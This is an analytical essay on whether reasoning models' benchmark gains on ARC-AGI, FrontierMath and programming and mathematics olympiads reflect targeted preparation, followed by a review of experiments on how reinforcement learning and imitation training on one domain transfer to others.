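The dollar figures are rough because OpenAI had not set a price for the model when ARC Prize tested it. ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper run on the 400 public evaluation puzzles cost $6,677, then raised the estimate to $66,772 after changing its assumption about the price per token. Even the lowest estimates per puzzle were well above the roughly $5 that ARC Prize paid people to solve one. The more expensive setting used about 172 times as much computing power as the cheaper one and scored 12 percentage points higher.

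Memorised answers can't explain most of the result. The model scored 82.8% and 91.5% on the public evaluation puzzles, which might have leaked, and only a few points lower on the hidden ones. OpenAI researchers said the ARC puzzles were a tiny part of the training data and that they had not tuned the finished model for the test. Earlier contest entrants had trained on far more puzzles of this type, many of them artificial.

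The effect of those 300 puzzles is harder to measure because ARC Prize did not test an otherwise identical model without them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 also differed from the model trained on the puzzles in other ways. It could process images, had less computing power available for each question, and had further training for chat and other products. OpenAI said that it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI, although ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are public. The fall from 75.7% to 53% could come from any of these changes.

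The 53% score is more informative than the fall. GPT-4o had scored 5%, and ordinary systems that write out a single chain of thought tended to score about 30%. Much of the improvement over earlier models therefore remained without direct training on the puzzles or spending thousands of dollars per question. It would have been a mistake to dismiss the whole December result as targeting.

There were still reasons to doubt that the puzzles measured general ability. ARC Prize noted that simple programs that try huge numbers of candidate rules had scored up to 50% years earlier, and that a large collection of contest entries that used little compute could together reach 81%. Mike Bober-Irizar, who analysed the failures, found that larger grids hurt language models' performance much more than people's. He argued that part of o3's jump came more from its ability to keep track of a large grid than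 from reasoning about the rule.

Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power, and a smart person to score over 95%. The released o3 scored below 3%, but it used much less computing power than the December version, so its score does not properly test his forecast.

### Who had seen FrontierMath

OpenAI also announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that its contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing this before the announcement. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned 300 problems and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50.

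Having the answers doesn't mean OpenAI trained on them. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to use the problems in training, and OpenAI denied using them to guide the development of o3. Outsiders can't confirm either statement. The 50 withheld problems were meant as a check, but the set was still incomplete in January, and 50 problems are too few for a precise estimate. A model with a true success rate of 25% could easily score anywhere from 13% to 37% on them by chance.

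Epoch AI ran its own test of the released o3 and published the result on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The model scored about 10%, compared with the 25% that OpenAI had claimed earlier (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*). There are more ordinary explanations for the drop than leaked answers. Epoch AI said it had used a newer set of 290 problems, while the earlier set had 180. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for practical use and speed, according to BusinessGhana.

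OpenAI's original chart also had two bars for o3. The forum post *o3* estimated the lower one at about 7% and guessed that it showed a single attempt per problem. OpenAI's Mark Chen had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". If the guess is right, the released model did about as well as the December model had done in ordinary use, and heavy test-time compute accounts for most of the 25%. That would explain the result without supposing that OpenAI broke its promise.

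The 25% score was also easy to misread because the benchmark's problems varied so much in difficulty. A quarter were at the level of mathematical olympiads or undergraduate courses, half were at graduate level, and only a quarter resembled early research. o3 solved some problems at every level, but a forecaster who took the score to show competence in research mathematics would have updated too far.

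### A specialised and a general model at the programming olympiad

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) allows a closer comparison of targeted and general training. It describes o1-ioi, a version of o1 that OpenAI built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI gave o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and trained it to answer in the contest's format.

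They also wrote an elaborate system for choosing which programs to submit. It split each problem into the subtasks that the contest scores separately and generated 10,000 programs for each subtask. It then ran the programs on 256 made-up inputs, grouped those that gave identical outputs, and ranked the groups using a learned score and test results. It submitted 50 programs per problem, the most the rules allow, starting with the hardest subtasks.

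o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Fifty randomly chosen programs would have scored 156 on average, so the selection system was worth 57 points. When OpenAI ignored the rules and submitted all 10,000 programs, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had already written programs good enough for gold, but neither it nor the hand-made system could reliably identify them.

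OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems. It scored 395.64 with 50 submissions, enough for gold, and used almost none of this machinery. OpenAI generated 1,024 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check its work by writing a slow but simple program and comparing the answers with those of the faster program intended for submission.

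On Codeforces, a contest website with ratings like those in chess, about three quarters of the specialised system's gain over o1 came from choosing among attempts, and the rest from extra programming training. o1 was rated 1,673. The extra training raised that to 1,807, discarding programs that failed the published examples raised it to 2,092, and the rest of the selection system raised it to 2,214. o3 reached 2,724 without the hand-made strategy.

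This is good evidence that further reinforcement learning can replace engineering for a particular contest. It is weaker evidence that o3 was general in Chollet's sense, because OpenAI had trained it heavily on checkable tasks, and programming is one of the main ones. o3 also had more training than o1-ioi and was run after the contest, though OpenAI says the training data ended before the contest and a search found none of the contest problems in that data.

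o3 also beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs, so its gains went beyond contest puzzles. OpenAI gives no such score for o1-ioi, which would have shown whether the olympiad training helped with ordinary software work or got in its way.

Specialised engineering still helped weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Their method resembles one OpenAI had just abandoned. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each in turn. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) described a series of steps specialised for contests, from collecting problems and writing artificial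 solutions to reinforcement learning and repeated correction of answers. A gold medal from such a system is mainly evidence that these methods work for programming contests.

### The 2025 mathematical olympiad

Reasoning models had seemed clearly weak at writing proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov et al., 2025) tested leading models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the contest, with people marking the full arguments. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with about 25% of the points, while most models earned less than 5%. Many of those low-scoring models did very well on contests that ask only for a final number. Training that rewards only the final answer may explain the gap.

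In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the threshold for gold. Both models solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The contest's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own.

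OpenAI said the result came from general advances in reinforcement learning and in using more computing power per question, with no method made specifically for the contest. Google DeepMind also used a general model, but disclosed some targeting. It had trained the model on extra theorem-proving data, given it access to a collection of good solutions, and added hints about olympiad problems to its instructions.

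Both companies trained models for mathematics, so the result is consistent with heavy targeting of the domain. It still surprised anyone who believed reinforcement learning could improve only answers that a simple program can mark. OpenAI did not publish enough about its method for outsiders to judge how general it was. The problems were new, which rules out leaked questions but doesn't show how much olympiad practice the model had had.

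### The replacements for the old tests

Scores on harder replacement benchmarks mostly rose quickly, which would be unexpected if the scores of 2024 and 2025 had come only from preparation for particular tests. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from the released o3's 3% to about 95% in 2026. Progress was slower among the cheap systems in the public contest. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24% on the hidden puzzles among 1,455 teams.

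Chollet and colleagues call the refinement loop the main theme of that contest. In this loop, the software proposes a solution to a puzzle, then repeatedly gets feedback and revises it. The method suits ARC puzzles because each one comes with worked examples, which the software can use to check a candidate rule immediately. The improvement may carry over to other tasks with quick feedback, but few ordinary jobs come with worked examples that settle whether an answer is right.

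ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of ARC-AGI-1, so developers could prepare by training on similar puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, switched to small interactive games with no instructions, in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. In ARC Prize's testing, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 when the new test was released, and no leading model scored above about 0.5%. Near-perfect performance on the earlier puzzles had carried over very little to the games. The games also require exploration over many moves, so part of the difference may come from the games being harder.

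The low scores lasted only a few months. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The model scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, which let it use OpenAI's features for managing long histories.

The 37-point gap between those two scores comes from the software around the model. Whether this counts as targeting depends on how much the software helps with other tasks. If OpenAI's customers get the same features and those features help with any long task, 99.9% is a fair measure of the product, but 62.7% is the better guide if the features help mainly with these games. ARC Prize uses the lower figure to compare models from different companies, and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

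The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness needs another explanation, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Models became more capable over those six months, but developers also had time to practise on similar games. A test's first scores are the most useful to a forecaster, because developers have had the least time to prepare. These first scores suggest that the models of early 2026 were much narrower than their ARC-AGI-1 scores implied. The later scores show that developers could close this kind of gap quickly once they knew about it.

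FrontierMath followed the same pattern. When Epoch AI added a fourth tier of especially hard research problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only one that no model had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The corrections make the two scores hard to compare exactly, but they can't explain most of the rise. Because the problems came from many fields of mathematics, this is strong evidence of broad ability within the subject, but much weaker evidence about work outside it.

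The cost of good results also fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 per puzzle, while the December 2024 version of o3 cost $4,560 per puzzle and scored lower. o3's best result was an early view of performance that became cheap in little more than a year. A forecaster who ignored it because nobody would pay that much for ordinary work would have missed this, though the price was a reasonable ground for discounting the result at the time.

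### Two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a popular explanation for this mixture of high scores and narrowness in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career. He thinks current models resemble the first, because developers collect every contest problem they can find, create more, and train on all of them.

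This is Chollet's argument about efficiency in a more familiar form. As evidence, Sutskever pointed to the contrast between models' benchmark scores and their performance in everyday use. A model might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suggested that researchers may cause part of the problem without cheating, by taking ideas for new training tasks from the tests they want their next model to do well on.

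Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar point in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*. Benchmarks and RLVR both need a way to mark answers automatically, so developers can use almost any benchmark as a template for a training environment. They can create tasks that closely resemble the test, and the model improves on those tasks while remaining weak at other things. Karpathy said he had largely lost trust in benchmarks during 2025, and asked what it would look like to beat every one of them and still not have AGI.

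His argument implies that keeping questions secret, the usual defence against leaks, doesn't help much if a developer can write thousands of similar ones.

The best reply is that general models have repeatedly overtaken specialised ones, which we would not expect if high scores came mainly from narrow preparation. OpenAI built o1-ioi for the International Olympiad in Informatics, but its more general o3 scored higher on the same contest. At the 2024 IMO, Google DeepMind's specialised systems earned a silver medal, but people had to translate the problems into formal language, and some problems took up to three days of computing. A year later, its general model earned gold within the contest's time limit, working directly from the ordinary text.

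This reply is effective against the idea that developers need a separate system for each test. It is less effective against Sutskever's argument, because a general model may have had the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice in every subject. Such a model would beat specialists on many benchmarks but still learn slowly when given something new. Its developer could keep adding subjects, but that would do less to bring forward milestones that require a system to learn unfamiliar work from little experience.

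## Whether training on one domain improves others

Sutskever's comparison assumes that 10,000 hours of practice in one subject do little to improve performance in others. In 2025 researchers began to test this on reasoning models by training them on one kind of task and measuring how their performance on other kinds changed.

How much training improves performance on other tasks depends heavily on how similar those tasks are to the training tasks. The most similar are new problems in the same domain, as when R1-Zero practised competition mathematics and improved on the AIME. Tasks in another domain where a program can check the answers are less similar, such as programming tasks after training on mathematics. The least similar are open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or writing a speech, which no program can mark. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paying Less Generalization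 Tax* that much of the evidence cited for generalisation covers only transfer within the same domain, such as a shopping agent that moves from Amazon to eBay.

Training can also damage a model's existing abilities. In the illustrative model, τ would then be negative, and a high score on the targeted test would go with worse performance elsewhere.

### What people expected in January 2025

Shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at the research institute Allen AI, argued that reasoning training would transfer to other domains in Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize*. A chain of thought lets a model split a hard problem into smaller ones and keep the intermediate results in the text. In Lambert's view, a model that learns to do this well has learned to spend more computation on harder problems, which is useful for nearly any task. He expected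 ample evidence of transfer by the end of 2025.

He mentioned as early signs that R1 ranked near the top of a leaderboard for creative writing and humour, and that OpenAI had reported good results on unfamiliar safety scenarios. Neither is clean evidence that training on maths and code improves other skills, because both companies had also trained for other things. DeepSeek had used reward models that scored R1's helpfulness, and OpenAI had used a language model to check answers against its safety policies.

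Sceptics suspected that reasoning training might only build something like the verifier into the model. The model would become good at judging which proof steps or lines of code will pass, but this would not help with real-life plans that no program can check. They also noted that larger models trained on more text had improved at mathematics and everything else together, and that nobody had shown that reasoning training had the same effect.

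The argument about copying the verifier is weaker for mathematics than it appears, because the model never sees the answer key and has to learn ways of reaching the answer. Some of these methods may be useful in other domains, but they may also be specific to mathematics, such as substituting a solution back into an equation.

For *Will Scaling Reasoning Models Like o3 and R1 Unlock Superhuman Reasoning?*, Chris Barber asked researchers and commentators to choose between three outcomes: strong reasoning across most logical tasks, some generalisation that might need retraining for each domain, or minimal generalisation. He published 13 named replies on 26 January 2025. Several were close to the middle option, including those of Karthik Narasimhan, a co-author of the first GPT paper, and Steve Newman, a co-founder of Google Docs.

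Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, disagreed that transfer would be minimal, because he saw reasoning as a very general skill that is also needed for planning, for example. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen thought transfer depended on the training data. The more developers trained on a few domains such as programming, the less transfer he expected, because the models would become ultra-specialised. Finbarr Timbers, formerly of DeepMind, saw no evidence of general transfer but found it extremely plausible.

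The thirteen people Barber asked are not a representative sample, and most were guessing. Jacob Buckman, the founder of Manifest AI, said only experiments could settle the question. Besiroglu suggested collecting ideas for experiments whose results would differ depending on whether transfer is weak or strong.

### Transfer between checkable domains

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train seven copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Base, an Alibaba model that had learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. They trained six of the copies on 3,000 problems each, with a different domain for each copy, and the seventh on all 18,000 problems.

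The logic problems included ARC-AGI puzzles. In the simulation problems, the model had to predict a piece of code's output or infer its input without running the code. The table problems were questions about data in tables. Each row below shows one trained copy's gains over the raw model, in percentage points.

| Trained on | Maths | Programming | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
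| Maths | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Programming | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Tables | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 |
| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |

No score fell, and nearly all rose. But the copy trained on mathematics gained 17.0 points in mathematics and an average of only 2.7 in the other five domains. The ratio of these gains gives a τ of roughly 0.16. The copy trained on programming gained 9.3 points in programming and an average of 3.9 elsewhere, for a τ of about 0.4. Both values are approximate because a percentage point is harder to gain on some tests than on others.

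The gains varied even more with the domain tested than with the domain used for training. Training on science questions improved the model's mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics problems did, while training on domains other than logic never raised its logic score by more than 4.4 points. Cheng and colleagues think the base model's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so further training on almost any domain could bring out those skills. They think logic puzzles, simulation and tables were less common in that data, so the model needed training on each of them to improve. This explanation fits the results, but they did not vary the pretraining data, so it remains a hypothesis.

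The researchers tested each copy on 13 tasks every ten training steps and reported the version with the best average. This favours versions that happen to do well outside the domain they were trained on, so it may have made transfer look a little stronger. A model more than four times as large, with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), showed much the same pattern.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, also found that training on mathematics improves programming and vice versa. They tested 18 published models, and the versions from before reinforcement learning, on 16 benchmarks. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in programming. Those trained only on programming gained 9.5 points in programming and 15.4 in mathematics.

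It is less clear whether mathematics or programming helps the other more. When Hu and colleagues trained their own models, training on mathematics helped programming more reliably than the reverse. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, training on programming raised mathematics scores by 5.9 points, but training on mathematics raised programming scores by only 2.6.

### The transferability index

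Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tried to put transfer into one number. For each benchmark, they divide the model's gain by its score before training, which gives a relative gain. They then average the relative gains within each group of benchmarks and compute

transferability index = (average relative gain on the other group ÷ average relative gain on mathematics) × 100

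A positive index means a model that improved at mathematics also improved on a given group of tasks, and a negative index means it got worse on them. One group contains other reasoning tasks, such as programming, science questions and planning. The other contains tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

The calculation is easiest to follow for a model they trained themselves. They took Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and gave it reinforcement learning on 47,000 mathematics problems, with a reward only for correct answers. These are its scores on the mathematics tests and on the tasks that need little reasoning:

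| Test | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 55.7% | +328% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3% | 38.0% | +309% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 60.4% | 87.8% | +45% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 27.9% | 33.8% | +21% |
| **Average, mathematics** | | | **+175.9%** |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0% | 28.2% | +182% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 74.0% | +9% |
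| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | +1% |
| HaluEval (recognising invented facts) | 35.7% | 40.7% | +14% |
| **Average, little reasoning** | | | **+51.6%** |

The index is 51.6 ÷ 175.9 × 100 = 29.3. Nearly nine tenths of the gain comes from CoQA, where the raw model had scored only 10%. Without CoQA the index would be about 5, so the transfer is less solid than it looks.

The index for other reasoning tasks has the same problem. Huan and colleagues report it as 79.6, although their benchmark scores give 83.9. Most of it comes from a multiple-choice planning test, on which the model rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the index drops to 15. Two copies trained to imitate worked solutions scored even higher on the test, at about 69%. The raw model probably struggled to answer in the required form, and any kind of further training fixed this.

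Dividing by the gain in mathematics also inflates the index when that gain is small. One of the copies trained by imitation received an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, about nine times that of the model trained by reinforcement learning, largely because the copy had hardly improved at mathematics.

The index is therefore a fair guide to the direction of transfer but a poor guide to its size, so the plain scores are more useful. After training on mathematics alone, the model's score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming problems and from 42.6% to 57.7% on difficult science questions, but only from 37.6% to 40.2% on exams for healthcare specialists.

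Huan and colleagues also evaluated more than 20 models that other developers had trained. Of the 15 models for which they list the index, 14 had a positive value on other reasoning tasks. Their claim that most of the models failed to transfer their gains in mathematics holds only for tasks that need little reasoning.

### Knowledge-heavy and open-ended tasks

Transfer was much weaker when Hu and colleagues looked at law, finance and medicine. The published models that had been trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 on these knowledge-heavy subjects. Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a small, 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, each on up to 40,000 problems from one field. The copy trained on mathematics and the copy trained on programming both got worse at the knowledge-heavy questions.

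Hu and colleagues explain this by the structure of the reasoning. Solutions in mathematics and programming follow definite logical steps, whereas a legal question may depend on conflicting evidence or a long document. Their third copy, which practised on knowledge-heavy questions, improved at mathematics. They conclude that loosely structured reasoning includes the skills that mathematics needs. But that copy also got worse at the kind of questions it practised on, so a simpler explanation is that such a small model doesn't know enough law or medicine for better reasoning to make much difference.

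The 18 published models gained an average of 2.9 points inside their training domain and lost an average of 3.2 points outside it, but individual results varied widely. Eight models got worse even in the domain they had trained on, and across all 18, changes outside the training domain ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. Reinforcement learning by small developers often goes wrong, so the averages mix cases where training failed with cases where its gains failed to transfer.

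Questions about law and medicine have answers that a program can mark, but *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested open-ended conversation. Earlier comparisons had usually changed both the questions a model practised on and the way its answers earned rewards at once, so Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, rewarding some for correct answers and others using a reward model, a network that scores whole responses according to human preferences.

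AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test conversation. In both, another language model compares the tested model's response with a fixed opponent's and picks the better one. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, and AlpacaEval adjusts it for response length. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
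| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, correct answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Yin and colleagues emphasise that training with checkable rewards leaves a model far behind in conversation. More checkable questions did not help, since another model trained on 230,000 of them from many fields scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. But training on competition mathematics alone still transferred substantially, producing 45% as much improvement as conversation training on AlpacaEval and 71% as much on Arena-Hard.

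Some of the improvement is probably the same effect as in the planning test, where a raw model learns to give a proper answer at all. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, the raw model scored 32.9 on HumanEval, well below the smaller one. The larger model probably wasn't that much worse at programming, so part of its rise to 87.2 after training on mathematics must be ability that it already had but didn't show.

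Better formatting can't explain all of the improvement. Yin and colleagues examined the errors on MATH500 and found that the share of answers with faulty reasoning had fallen from 26.6% to about 20%, while badly formatted answers had been rare from the start. They did not report a similar breakdown for programming or conversation.

The scores for conversation also depend on the judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the AlpacaEval score of the copy trained on mathematics fell from 29.9 to 8.9, and that of the copy trained on conversation fell from 61.2 to 21.9. The copy trained on conversation still scored higher, so its advantage is better established than the absolute amount of transfer.

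The copy trained on conversation matched the others on MATH500 without being trained on answer keys. Some of the benefit that seems specific to checkable rewards may therefore come from any reasonable reinforcement learning on a base model. Checkable rewards still had a small advantage on the hardest mathematics, with 14.3% on the AIME compared with 11.7%.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

The most discouraging results come from agents, which are models that act over many steps. Liu and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four simulated text environments at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were a household, an online shop, a laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target.

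Training in the household environment raised the agent's success there from 26% to 73%, but its success in the shop environment fell from 34% to 15%. Success in the environment not used for training fell in 16 of the 18 combinations that Liu and colleagues tested, and rose by less than two percentage points in the other two.

Llama's success in the shop fell from 34% to 15% after Sokoban training, which may partly be because it had only just learned the skill. It had almost no success there until Liu and colleagues gave it 20 steps of practice before the experiment. They also prepared a second starting version, which had first imitated recorded attempts at the household, shop and laboratory tasks. This version's success in the shop fell only from 38% to 34% after Sokoban training. But the recordings did not include Sokoban, and the second version did worse than the first at Sokoban after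 training on other tasks. Imitating the recordings protected the abilities they covered, possibly at the expense of others.

Similarity between environments poorly predicted which training would do the least harm. Agents trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, kept more of their skill in the laboratory environment than agents trained in the household environment, even though the household is much more like the laboratory. Liu and colleagues suggest that training does less damage when the environment requires long plans and presents a lot of information.

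Four environments are too few to establish this, so a further test added irrelevant details to the descriptions, such as the colour of a wall. An agent succeeded at 21.9% of household tasks before training in the shop, 17.0% after training without the added details, and 25.8% after training with them. In the other 14 of the 15 comparisons, agents still scored below their starting level with the added details.

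Changing the reward may produce skills that carry over better. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for each task separately. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of tasks in the same environment and also rewarded them for doing well on later ones. Between tasks, an agent could write itself a note about what it had found out.

One environment is a game in which the player crosses a frozen lake without falling through the holes. The four controls are labelled A to D, and their directions change with every new environment, so an agent can't know in advance which letter moves the player up. After training, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from about 18% to 45% on the first task, and from 28% to 76% on the fourth, by which time it could have worked out the controls and written them down.

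This skill is close to intelligence in Chollet's sense, because the model has become better at learning how an unfamiliar environment works. Chen and colleagues say the skill could generalise across domains, and call their experiments a proof of concept. Learning the controls of another frozen lake is still transfer within a single game. The result suggests that transfer depends on what developers reward, but it doesn't outweigh the losses Liu and colleagues measured with ordinary training.

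### Why imitation does more damage

The training method also matters. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. Huan and colleagues used this method to train two further copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, with solutions written by a larger model. They kept only solutions that reached the right answer.

One of these copies scored 52.0% on the 2024 AIME, close to the 55.7% scored by the model trained by reinforcement learning. But its score for following exact instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, and its score for recognising invented facts fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. The model trained by reinforcement learning improved slightly on both. Models from other developers show the same difference. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine models trained by imitation had a negative index, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning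 had a positive one.

In one test, Huan and colleagues asked models to write an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting, then counted the tokens that each trained model ranked differently from the original model. There were 14 in the reply from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 158 in the reply from a copy trained by imitation. The second reply was full of words like "Hmm" and "Wait", which the model had learned from mathematical chains of thought and which didn't help with the email.

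The likely reason is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own attempts. An update can only raise the probability of text the model already wrote some of the time, so most of its behaviour changes little. Imitation pushes the model towards another model's text, including many words it would rarely have chosen itself. Learning to produce that text changes weights that other tasks also use.

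In the 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues identify on-policy training as the key to transfer, whether the training is reinforcement learning or supervised. If they are right, transfer depends on the model learning from its own attempts, and rewards are only one way to use those attempts.

On-policy training, in which a model learns from its own attempts, better explains why old abilities survive than why they improve. It doesn't guarantee that they survive, since the agents that Liu and colleagues trained this way still got worse in other domains.

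Lambert's explanation for the improvements has some support. Liu and colleagues found that letting agents reason step by step during training did not always raise their success in the training environment, but was important for preserving their success in other environments. We would expect this if a chain of thought is a general tool. However, the finding doesn't show that the agents had learned to divide their computation well. Shared methods or familiar subject matter could also explain much of the transfer between mathematics and programming.

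### Why the experiments disagree

The starting model explains a good part of the disagreement. Huan, Cheng, Yin and their colleagues started with raw models and found mostly positive transfer. Hu, Liu and their colleagues started with models that could already follow instructions or reason at length, and found little transfer or outright losses. A raw model can gain a lot from learning to answer properly and to think before answering, and those habits help on every test. A model that already has them learns less of general value from further training on mathematics.

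This pattern has exceptions. Hu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, on mathematics. It gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues trained each of their raw models until its scores stopped rising, so that learning the answer format would not dominate the results.

Response length may also matter. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training on mathematics left the model's score on GPQA, a set of science questions, at 43.4%. In the one by Huan and colleagues, it raised the GPQA score by 15 points. Yin and colleagues limited responses during training to about 3,000 tokens, while Huan and colleagues allowed 16,000. But Huan and colleagues also used a model more than three times as large, so it's unclear from this comparison whether longer thinking made the difference.

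Experiments that start from trained models are probably the better guide for forecasters assessing a leading developer's new model, because the developer's existing models already answer properly and reason at length, and the open question is what further training adds. The large general gains in experiments that start from raw models may better describe what happened when developers first introduced reasoning training. If so, part of the transfer around the time of o1 was a gain that developers can't repeat.

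### From small experiments to frontier models

All of these experiments are tiny by the standards of the leading developers. The models have between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues trained each copy on about 61,000 attempts, which took around three hours on a single machine with eight processors. DeepSeek used more than 80 times as many attempts to train R1-Zero, and the leading developers have had almost two more years to scale up their training.

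It is unclear whether greater scale would increase transfer between domains. Buckman expected transfer to go from minimal to broad as developers add computing power and data, while Gwern expected specialisation if they add them in only a few domains. Hu and colleagues found some support for Gwern. As they trained a model on mathematics, the gap between its gains in mathematics and in other domains widened before levelling off. The gap was also wider in larger versions of the same published models. But they studied narrowly trained models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the trend may not continue in models many times larger.

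The leading developers also don't train on one domain at a time. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, one copy of the model was trained on all six domains. In mathematics, programming and science, it did better than every specialist, and in the other three domains it scored at most two points below the best specialist. It was trained on six times as many problems in total as each specialist, but no more from any one domain. Combining domains therefore did little harm to performance, and a developer can get a broadly capable model this way even if training on each domain does little to improve the others.

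Outsiders can't easily check how much training a leading developer's reasoning model on one domain improves it on others. The developers publish little about this, and they don't release versions of a model that differ only in the domains they were trained on.

The small experiments support different values of τ depending on how far the target domain is from the training domain. Between mathematics and programming, a moderate positive value is reasonable. For knowledge-heavy work and for agents in new environments, a value near zero fits the evidence better, and a negative one is possible when the training is narrow. Open-ended conversation falls in between, and much of the measured gain there was in raw models that had not yet learned to answer well.

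In his reply to Barber, Gwern argued that the important question was how easily developers could set up verifiers or judging models for each new domain. If they can do it quickly for every important kind of work, they can keep making progress without much transfer between domains. The six-domain experiment suggests he was right about domains where a program or a small judging model can mark the answers, but it included no task as open-ended as running a project or advising a client.

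## Whether the gains are new ability, existing ability or longer thinking

The transfer experiments mostly measured how often a model succeeds on a single attempt, before and after training. That score can rise because training gave the model a new ability, because it made the model reliably use an ability it already had (elicitation), or because the model thinks for longer. Longer thinking is a form of inference scaling, which means using more computation on each question to raise performance.

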